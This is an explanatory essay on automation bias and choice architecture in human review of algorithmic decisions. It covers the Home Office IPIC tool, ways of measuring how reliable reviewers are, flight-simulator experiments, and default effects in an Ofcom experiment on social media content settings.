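# Automation bias and choice architecture in human review of algorithmic decisions

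## What reviewers are asked to do, and how to measure whether they do it

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It becomes a practical problem wherever an organisation lets software propose decisions and relies on a person to stop the bad ones. Immigration offices, hospitals, employers and software firms all work this way, and many laws require it. The usual name for this arrangement is "human in the loop", which means that a person must act or approve before an automated decision takes effect. That person, the reviewer, sees the output and may accept, change or reject it.

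The act of review can be very small, as it is in Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a program run by the Home office, the UK's interior ministry. IPIC's rules include or exclude records on certain conditions and return a list of cases in order of priority, each with a recommended next immigration action to consider. A member of staff is given the case file and the recommendation, and presses one button to accept it, meaning that the action is appropriate, or another to reject it.

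The Home Office had to describe the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information regulator, during a freedom of information dispute. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the ministry sets no targets for accepting or rejecting, and it encourages staff to reject actions that are not appropriate. Accepting an action does not start it, because someone must still enter it in the main casework system. The man who had requested the documents thought they pointed to wider use of the tool in immigration decisions, but the ICO sided with the Home Office.

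Four parties have a stake in a review step like this. The builder writes the rules or trains the model, and usually decides what the screen shows. The organisation that uses the system sets the workload and decides what happens to staff who reject a lot. The reviewer clicks to accept or reject each recommendation. The person the decision affects seldom sees any of this. At the Home Office, the builder and the user are the same body, because the ministry developed the rules internally. Elsewhere, a vendor sells the system and may never meet a reviewer. When something goes wrong, the click can be traced to a named reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails.

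A click can also represent very different amounts of work. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement*, guidance on automated decisions, describes a hiring manager who weighs one candidate's score, profile and responses. It also describes a candidate whom a manager rejects with a click because of a low automated score. A log of clicks would look the same for both decisions.

### How a review goes wrong

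In Kathleen Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias, people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they rely on the machine's answer instead of carefully finding and weighing the information themselves. Later work still quotes this definition, including *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring.

This leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when prescribing software raises a false alarm and a doctor cancels a drug her patient needs. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alarm appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with deliberately faulty alerts, found both. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect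 ones raised them by 86.6%, so relying on the software was not foolish in itself. Omission errors are easy to overlook on a screen like IPIC's, because a case that the rules wrongly leave out never reaches the reviewer, who has no way to correct the error there.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. A caseworker who read every file in her first month and now reads one in twenty has grown complacent if the tool errs often enough to justify reading them all. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), trace complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do in most offices. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate things. Romeo and Conti, in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025),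 a review of 35 studies, use the terms interchangeably. The distinction still seems worth keeping, because a reviewer who never opens the file needs time or a reason to open it, and these will do little for a reviewer who reads the file and defers to the tool anyway.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on the judgment that follows it. An insurance assessor who would have put the damage at £4,000 sees the software's estimate of £9,000 and writes down £7,500. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted this kind of shortcut. Cognitive forcing designs try to prompt such thinking, for instance by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's.

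Reviewers can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. For example, a radiologist might see a program miss one fracture and ignore the program from then on, although it misses fewer fractures than she does. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can be especially damaging to trust. A reviewer who rejects a lot of advice may therefore be either vigilant or averse to the algorithm.

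Some of this depends more on the screen and the workplace than on the reviewer. Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a chooser, including their order, defaults, wording and the effort each takes. A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing or only confirms, as when an office printer uses both sides of the paper unless someone unticks a box. Friction is the time, clicks or justification that an option requires, as when a gym lets people join online but leave only by letter. Defaults and friction don't remove any options, so the choice stays formally free, whether on a social media settings page or a review screen.

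When accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it opens a box for written reasons, the reviewer can still do either, but rejecting takes more effort. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which evens out the effort. It also recommends that overriding not hurt reviewers' careers where managers measure throughput, a deterrent that redesigning the buttons would not remove.

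### Three measures

The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The override rate alone doesn't show whether the overridden outputs were wrong or correct.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 30. Reviewer A corrects 25 wrong outputs but turns 5 correct ones into errors, leaving 30 errors in total (25 missed and 5 new). Reviewer B corrects 10 and turns 20 correct ones into errors, leaving 60 (40 missed and 20 new). With no reviewer, there would have been 50 errors.

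| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| False override rate | 0% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Errors left | 50 | 30 | 60 |

The same 3% override rate goes with a useful review and a harmful one. The arithmetic behind the last row is simple: errors left equal the wrong outputs, minus those that the reviewer corrects, plus the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. A review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. (This assumes that every override either fixes an error or makes one. A reviewer who can type in an answer of her own may also swap one wrong answer for another, which raises the override rate and changes nothing else.)

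Reviewer B spots errors far better than chance but still increases the total number of errors. Someone who rejected 30 outputs at random would catch one or two wrong ones and turn the rest from correct to wrong, leaving about 77 errors. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 950 to 50, or 19 to 1, so review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false override rate. Reviewer A's catch rate is 95 times the false override rate, while B's is only 9.5 times. This threshold rises as the system becomes more accurate, so a reviewer who reduced errors with last year's system may increase them with this year's.

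These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. B's review prevents ten errors and introduces twenty, so it is worth having if leaving a wrong output in place does more than twice the harm of spoiling a correct one. Someone has to judge how the two harms compare, because click logs don't record it.

The catch rate on its own would also be misleading, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. The catch rate corresponds to hits and the false override rate to false alarms. A reviewer can get more hits just by becoming more suspicious, but this also produces more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the reviewer has to become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, which requires visible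 cues and enough time to notice them.

Researchers use other names for much the same quantities. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A catch rate of 20% therefore means over-reliance in 80% of the cases where the machine was wrong. Eight of the 22 studies also report how often people agreed with the machine, which on an accept-or-reject screen is 100% minus the override rate. Raees and Papangelis object that agreement does not show whether the reliance was appropriate, as the two reviewers above illustrate.

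A catch rate doesn't show whether a reviewer who accepts a wrong output was swayed by the machine or would have made the same mistake alone. Only the first is automation bias. To separate them, an experimenter needs a comparison group that works without the aid, as the prescribing study had, or a record of what each person thought before seeing the advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed keep such a record. It can be used to calculate what *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls relative self-reliance. This measure takes the cases where the person's first answer was right, the machine's was wrong and the person ended up with one of the two, and gives the share in which the person kept the right one. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a "weight of advice", the degree to which people shift towards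 the machine's figure. An assessor who wrote down £4,000, then saw £9,000 and moved to £7,500, would have covered 70% of the distance.

### Field data and planted errors

An organisation that runs a review step can calculate the override rate from its logs. It usually cannot calculate the catch rate or the false override rate, because nobody has marked which outputs were wrong. If someone could do that reliably and easily, there would be little need for a reviewer. Sometimes the organisation never finds out which outputs were wrong. For example, a rejected applicant does not start the job, so the employer never learns whether the low score was a mistake.

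The override rate is still useful when separate tests have established how often the machine errs. With a 5% error rate and a 3% override rate, reviewers can catch at most 60% of errors, since 1,000 decisions would contain 50 errors and 30 overrides could fix at most 30 of them. If reviewers override nothing, they fix no errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, whatever is written in the process document. A high override rate proves much less. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent correction is not necessarily good oversight and recommends reading individual cases alongside the metrics.

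Another way to find the missing numbers is to re-examine a sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. This is slow because most checks find no error. Reviewer A accepted 970 outputs, 25 of them wrong, so an auditor who rechecks 100 should expect to find two or three errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives the rule of thumb that an organisation needs roughly 300 checks without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. The auditor must also be more reliable than the reviewer. The choice of what to sample matters too. The Home Office checks a random sample of data from IPIC's rules every year, but by its own description this tests the data and the rules rather than the staff who accept and reject its outputs.

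A planted error is a wrong output that someone inserts to measure whether reviewers catch it. Because the experimenter knows which outputs are right and which are wrong, they can calculate all three rates by counting. Employers can run these tests too, if they remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking the catch rate on planted errors over time, and Bengio and colleagues mention periodic "reliance drills" for staff. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists the absence of structured testing as a risk in itself.

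*Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can overstate detection, presumably because invented errors tend to be more conspicuous than those a system makes naturally. It also notes that people searching for rare targets miss them more often than common ones. An experiment in which every third output is wrong may therefore overstate how well reviewers would do at work if only one output in a hundred were wrong. The experiments also mostly test people who don't do these jobs. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

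Field records cover real reviewers with real caseloads but seldom reveal who was right, while experiments establish who was right but often use stand-in participants and artificial stakes. Both kinds of evidence bear on whether people who can overrule a machine, in a cockpit, a clinic or a benefits office, do so when it is wrong, and on how much that depends on how someone else designed the review step.

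## Pilots and students in flight simulators

The first measurements of automation bias come from aviation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an electronic checklist that recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots followed the faulty advice, while 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The effect of the electronic checklist is therefore the difference between the two groups, 50 percentage points.

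### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Mosier on a series of experiments later in the decade. *Automation*, her final report to the US space agency NASA, describes one that compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map, pressing a red or blue button whenever their aircraft passed a marker, and a set of gauges, pressing a button whenever one entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away for too long missed the event.

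For half of the students, the last quarter of the screen showed messages from an automated aid, which announced events and recommended responses. Skitka programmed it to fail on 12 of the 100 events. On six, it gave no message when a response was needed, and on the other six it gave a directive that contradicted the map or gauges. She warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that their other instruments were always right.

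| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, so a hard task or boredom can't explain these omission errors. (Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events, but her averages give 59%.) The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong directives, and only one of these students followed none. These commission errors have no comparison group, because the students without the aid had no directives to follow.

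Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 planted failures. The aid was therefore a net benefit unless a mistake during a failure is about twice as bad as any other mistake, which it easily might be in a cockpit.

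These students were not pilots, and they took part for course credit. The simulator also gave them an event roughly every 40 seconds and a planted failure every five or six minutes, so they were reminded far more often than an airline pilot is that the aid could fail.

### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. In one of the simulated flights, the system falsely warned of an engine fire. Every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine to idle on such a message alone. Some also remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown.

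The false memories are a problem for any organisation that relies on asking its reviewers how they work. A pilot who sincerely remembers checking would say so in an audit, and a caseworker presumably would too.

Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found a similar result with experienced air-traffic controllers, who used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked manually.

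### Steady reliability and fading skill

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed a fault. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system noticed far fewer of its failures. When the volunteers had only the monitoring to do, this difference disappeared and they caught nearly all the failures.

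This is awkward for anyone who runs a review step, because software buyers want steady reliability. It is also a reason to plant errors, which make a good system look slightly less steady to the reviewer.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying difficulty ten years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process control and flight decks. She observed that engineers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to make sure that the machine does it well. One of that person's two remaining tasks is to watch for rare failures, but decades of research on vigilance had already shown that people can't keep watching for long when almost nothing happens. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) made the same point about airliners, whose computers had become so reliable that a pilot might wait a very long time for a deviation.

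The other task is to take over when the machine fails. This takes skill, which people keep by practicing. An operator who only watches gets little practice, but has to step in when something unusual happens that the machine can't handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators intervene so seldom. (Programmers who supervise AI agents have begun to worry about losing their skills in the same way.) Bainbridge was making an argument, not reporting an experiment, and she didn't predict how fast any particular skill would fade.

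People can lose track of the situation much faster. Those who have only been supervising a system know less about its current state than those who have been operating it, so they need longer to take control. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines jumbo jet lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust by lowering the left wing, which hid how serious the problem was. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled to the right and dived. He had the skill to fly a jumbo jet by hand and eventually recovered the plane, but he had lost track of how much the autopilot had been correcting.

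A reviewer who reads only the cases that software sends her is in a similar position. She may still know the rules well but have little idea what normal cases look like now.

### Why people defer

Researchers have proposed several explanations for automation bias, and they aren't mutually exclusive. The oldest, which psychologists call the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, is that people save effort by thinking as little as a task allows, and they can stop looking once they have a recommendation.

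Skitka tested this idea with written scenarios. Two hundred students imagined being a pilot, a driver or the shift supervisor of a nuclear plant. In each scenario, a computer and the gauges disagreed, and Skitka stated how reliable each was. She scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the nuclear plant, so there was no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, most students went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had never looked at the gauges, rather than weighing and dismissing them.

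The scenarios also showed a preference for action, which she had previously only suspected. In the car scenario, when one source recommended pulling over and the other reported no problem, students tended to pull over if the neighbourhood was safe, even if the less reliable source had recommended it. In the nuclear plant scenario, they tended to choose an emergency shutdown, especially when a failure to act could release radioactivity. The aid in the simulator nearly always recommended an action, so some of the 3.92 commission errors may come from this preference and have little to do with computers.

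A second explanation is that people treat the machine as an authority. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Skitka's table also shows that students who thought wrong directives were more frequent made fewer errors, although she describes the opposite result in the text. But the students did not think the aid was infallible. They followed it when it was wrong even though they guessed, on average, that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

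Jovchevski and colleagues suggest how the two explanations, effort and trust, might fit together. In an early experiment by Skitka's group, all the relevant data were easy to reach, and a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people would follow advice that contradicted the data. In a later experiment, people had to look for the information, and the same belief was only a weak predictor. If that pattern is right, the effort required determines whether people look at the evidence, and trust matters more once they have it.

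People may also share responsibility with the machine, as they do with colleagues. Skitka cites research on "social loafing" in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as people working alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. In her own data, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66, the strongest relationship she found). However, they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, and someone who has just followed a machine for an hour may well say that the machine was responsible, whatever they were thinking at the time.

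The last explanation is attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both depend heavily on where people direct their attention. Manual work draws attention away from monitoring because performance on manual work drops as soon as people neglect it. They find complacency in both experts and beginners, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. The 1993 experiment fits this account well, since its volunteers monitored poorly only when they had other tasks.

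Skitka's results fit the attention explanation less well. If the students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the students without it, but they steered no better and found the flights just as difficult. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer. Having several tasks probably makes automation bias worse, but giving reviewers only one won't necessarily remove it.

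Alberdi et al. (2009) think that the usual terms, such as "over-reliance", have done some damage because they suggest that people trust the machine too much. Managers therefore respond with training or a new procedure, which do not address every cause, such as a reviewer's attention being elsewhere.

### Accountability, a second person and training

Researchers have tried to reduce automation bias by making people accountable for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or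 for the accuracy of their decisions. It isn't clear why accountability worked on students and not on pilots. Professional pilots may already assume that someone will examine their mistakes, so an experimenter's reminder adds little.

Skitka tested another possible remedy, adding a second crew member, by giving the same kind of simulated flights to 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other watched the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many errors as the students who flew alone. Across all the groups, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each.

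A second observer can catch what the first one missed only if the two look at different things or at different times, but here both were following the same message on the same screen. An employer who adds a second signature to a review step may have the same problem.

The same experiment compared three kinds of instruction. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them. That group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those who had to check and 3.84 for those who could. Half of the students also saw "Verify" next to every directive, which made no difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the published crew study, where the training reduced commission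 errors but not omission errors.

Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong directives. It makes some sense that the training reduced these errors but not omission errors. A directive at least prompts people to check something. When the aid is silent, they can avoid omission errors only by watching the instruments all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them. Cognitive forcing designs, which researchers have since tested on doctors, intervene earlier, before the user has any advice to defer to.

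### When deference is sensible

Some researchers doubt that there is much bias to correct. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued that nobody should call an operator complacent without working out how often an ideal operator would check. If a machine is nearly always right, even an ideal operator will check it only occasionally, and so will miss some failures. Anyone who counts only missed failures would mistake this for complacency.

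The argument can be put as an inequality. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, C the cost of an error that gets through, and k the cost of the check. Checking pays only if

p × d × C > k

Suppose an insurer's software gets 2% of claims wrong, a reviewer who reads the file catches 60% of those errors, and each error costs £500. Each check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × £500 = £6. A check that takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time at £30 an hour costs £5, so it is just worth doing. If the vendor then cuts the error rate to 1%, a check saves only £3 but still costs £5, so on these figures it makes financial sense for the reviewer to stop reading the files.

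The inequality omits false overrides, which further weaken the case for checking. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 0.5% of the correct outputs, and each of those mistakes costs £500 too, then at the original error rate they cost an average of £2.45 per file. This reduces the value of her check to £3.55 per file, so checking no longer pays even with the worse software.

This defence of deference has limits. A reviewer has to know p to use the formula, and someone who never checks can't notice that p has gone up, so checking a sample is useful even when no single check justifies the time it takes. The formula also combines losses that fall on different people. The reviewer spends the ten minutes, while the insurer or the claimant loses the £500, so deferring may be sensible for the reviewer but bad for the claimant. Skitka's students got their course credit either way, so C was close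 to zero for them and deferring to the aid was reasonable.

The more serious reply concerns k. Using contrary evidence takes almost no effort when it is already in front of someone, and the formula then recommends using it however reliable the machine is. Yet people sometimes fail to. The pilots in the 1992 simulation had instruments that contradicted the checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting evidence they could easily have consulted, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as something like negligence. They worry more about the strong form, because the operator has handed over the judgment she was there to exercise.

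Jovchevski and colleagues give an example from the 2003 Iraq War, when Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three crew members. Investigators found that the operators had accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. Wartime operators have seconds to decide and may be attacked themselves, so it's hard to say how much of this was bias. Jovchevski and colleagues say that errors due to an unreasonable workload shouldn't count as automation bias. That exclusion would also cover the errors of a caseworker whose employer gives her thirty seconds per file.

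In Skitka's scenarios, by contrast, students who saw both sources side by side showed no preference for the computer. But she had told them exactly how reliable each source was, and they had nothing else to do. Later laboratory work suggests that people make commission errors in different ways. Some never open the contradicting information, some open it and discount it, and others look straight at it without taking it in. This last group had already made the effort to check and gained nothing from it, so saving attention may explain their lapse but does little to justify their deference.

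So the formula can justify a good part of the behavior recorded in the simulators, especially leaving files unopened, but it offers much less justification for a reviewer who has the contrary evidence on her screen. It also treats k and d as fixed, although the screen's designer largely determines them. Checking a gauge takes a glance if it is next to the recommendation, but might take a minute if it is behind two menus. Skitka wanted displays in which the aid was less "psychologically loud", so that people would notice the other instruments. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's review, add that bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis.

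## Social media settings and the review screen

Social media companies and online shops have long known that the layout of a screen changes what people do on it. *Online Choice Architecture* (Sobolev and Lesic, 2022) describes how firms choose layouts through A/B testing, in which they show different versions of a page to different users and keep the one that performs better. Some firms run more than a thousand such tests a day. At Microsoft, a slight change in the shade of some colours was worth $10 million a year.

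Sobolev and Lesic treat choice architecture as a neutral tool. A default can save a shopper from retyping her address or leave her with the least private setting. The result depends heavily on how the firm measures performance. If it measures how long people stay or how often they buy, testing will favour designs that raise those numbers, even if nobody at the firm wants to mislead anyone.

### How a free choice gets steered

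The simplest way to influence a choice without forbidding anything is to preselect an option. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) explains that defaults work because keeping the preselected option takes no deliberation. Its example is organ donation, where participation is much higher in countries that presume consent than where people must sign up. But where the law presumes consent, someone who has never thought about donating counts as a participant. High participation therefore doesn't show that many people made a decision, and neither does a high acceptance rate on a review screen.

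People don't always stick with defaults. Windows comes with Microsoft's own browser, yet most users download another one, and many iPhone owners install Google Maps although Apple's map is already on the phone. When people have to pick a search engine from a screen with nothing preselected, an overwhelming majority still pick Google. A default seems to matter most when people don't know about the alternatives or don't care much about them.

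Companies can also make one option take more work than the other. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 articles on harmful interface designs, often called "dark patterns". One article studied ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their conversations out of future training data. They could either give up their chat history or keep it by finding a request hidden on a help page. None of the participants managed the second option. On TikTok, the like and share buttons are next to the video, while "not interested" appears only after a long press or a tap on "share".

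Ranking influences people before they make any choice. A feed shows a small part of what is available, and few users go looking for the rest. Hiding the "not interested" button makes this worse, because the ranking software receives plenty of evidence of what people watch but little of what they would rather not see.

In *Ban Cookie Banners*, Klonick (2025) argues that pop-ups asking for consent to tracking demand "repetitive, meaningless clicks" and have made people cynical about consent itself. Each request is reasonable on its own, but someone who sees twenty a day soon stops reading them.

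In the UK, only about a quarter of social media users say they have ever used the tools that limit sensitive content. Ibrahim and colleagues found that other controls, such as the one that turns off autoplay, are often so deep in the menus that most people never reach them. Because the settings exist, companies can still say that the user is in control.

### An experiment with content settings

The UK's Online Safety Act requires some platforms to give adults control over the content they see. In *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (2025), Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues at Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team tested how the design of these controls affects what users choose. They recruited 3,500 UK adults to a simulated platform called WeConnect. At sign-up, participants chose between "All content types" and "Reduced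 sensitive content". They then browsed 24 posts, of which 12 were sensitive under the first setting and two under the second. After browsing, they saw a prompt to keep or change their setting, and either option took one click.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the sign-up screen. The control version preselected nothing and put examples of sensitive content behind a "Learn more" link. Another version preselected "All content types", and a third showed the examples on the choice page. The last two presented the examples in a short tutorial, which people could skip in one version but not in the other.

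| Sign-up screen | Chose "Reduced sensitive content" |
|---|---|
| Nothing preselected | 24.4% |
| "All content types" preselected | 14.9% |
| Examples shown on the choice page | 29.4% |

Preselecting an option therefore cut the share of people who chose the other option by more than a third. The tutorials made no clear difference, and 73% of the people who could skip their tutorial did.

These results were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The effect of the default is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = −4.45). The effect of the examples is less certain (p = 0.04) and might not remain significant after correction.

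The main outcome was the share of people who kept their first choice. Shakhina and colleagues reasoned that if the default had pushed people into a setting they didn't want, more of them would change it after seeing the feed. In the control group, 87% kept their setting, and no other group differed significantly.

The default may have done no harm, since the people it moved may have been content to stay. The researchers suspect that some users had no strong preference between the two settings, but the result is too imprecise to settle the question. Its 95% confidence interval allows for a drop from 87% to roughly 82% in the default group. About ten in every hundred people were in "All content types" because of the default, so up to half of them could have switched back without the experiment detecting it. The others may have been content or may not have thought about the setting again.

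The experiment also suggests why the examples might have helped. At the end, participants sorted eight descriptions of posts into sensitive and not sensitive, and got 5.87 right on average. There were no significant differences between the groups, even though only five people in the control group had clicked "Learn more". People already knew what sensitive content was, but they didn't think about it unless it was on the page where they made the choice. A review screen that puts contrary evidence behind a link probably has the same problem, even when reviewers know what to look for.

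### How large are these effects?

Researchers disagree about how much defaults and other nudges affect behavior. A nudge is a change to choice architecture that steers people without removing options or changing prices much. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal that the average fell to 0.04 once they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of studies with striking results to be published more often than others.

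Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full records of two large American "nudge units", which run trials for government agencies, so unpublished failures were not left out. The average nudge in academic journals raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

Neither result shows that defaults are weak. The nudge units mostly tested letters and emails and seldom changed a default. In their reanalysis, Maier and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on the group of nudges that includes defaults, and noted that some nudges may well work even if the average one doesn't. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues' earlier analysis of 58 default studies (2019) found a large average effect of 0.68, but the effect varied a lot between studies, and publication bias could have inflated it too.

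The Ofcom experiment is better evidence than a typical published study, because the researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and published even though their main result was null. The experiment found a default effect of 0.34, half of Jachimowicz's average, for a choice that many participants may not have cared about. It would be a mistake to apply any of these numbers directly to insurance assessors or caseworkers, but the pattern that a default matters less to people who already have a firm view does seem to transfer.

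### What European law says about deceptive design

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance: giving some options more prominence than others, asking again after the user has already chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. The article does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law.

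The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, describes similar practices in its guidelines 3/2022 on social media interfaces. These include preselecting the most invasive option, prompting people repeatedly until they give in, and making a privacy setting take more steps than necessary. The guidelines interpret existing law and do not create new offences. Under European data protection law, a pre-ticked box already does not count as consent.

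Regulators have also targeted designs that keep people scrolling. *The default toggle is now a compliance problem*, from ZURB's design newsletter, reports that the EU has faulted Meta because users could dismiss its time-limit tool without effect, and that four US states want $1.4 trillion in penalties from the company over addictive design. The newsletter is a weak source for the legal details, and a court may award a very different sum. But it raises the good question of whether designers' controls change what people do or exist only so that the company can point to them. An employer could ask the same about its human reviewers and use their catch rate to answer it.

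### From the settings page to the review screen

Several researchers have connected choice architecture with algorithmic advice, to different extents. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that software that guides decisions acts as a choice architect because it directs people's attention towards what its designer prefers. *Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms* (2024) counts default settings, recommendations and the order of options as nudges, and brings up their use in organisations' decisions about people's opportunities. Ibrahim and colleagues extend the concept of dark patterns to AI interfaces in general, but only two of their 27 articles concern decision-support systems. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, develop one part of the connection furthest, with a mathematical model in which a recommendation acts as a default.

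| On social media | On a review screen | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected setting | Prefilled recommendation | McLaughlin and Spiess |
| Accepting is easy, refusing is laborious | One click to accept, a written reason to reject | McLaughlin and Spiess, for any cost of deviating |
| Ranked feed | Order of the queue | Inference from Yeung's general argument |
| Repeated requests for consent | Repeated approval prompts | Informal comparisons by programmers |
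| "The user is in control" | "A person made the decision" | Inference |

The comparison as a whole is also an inference, and none of these authors tests it on working reviewers.

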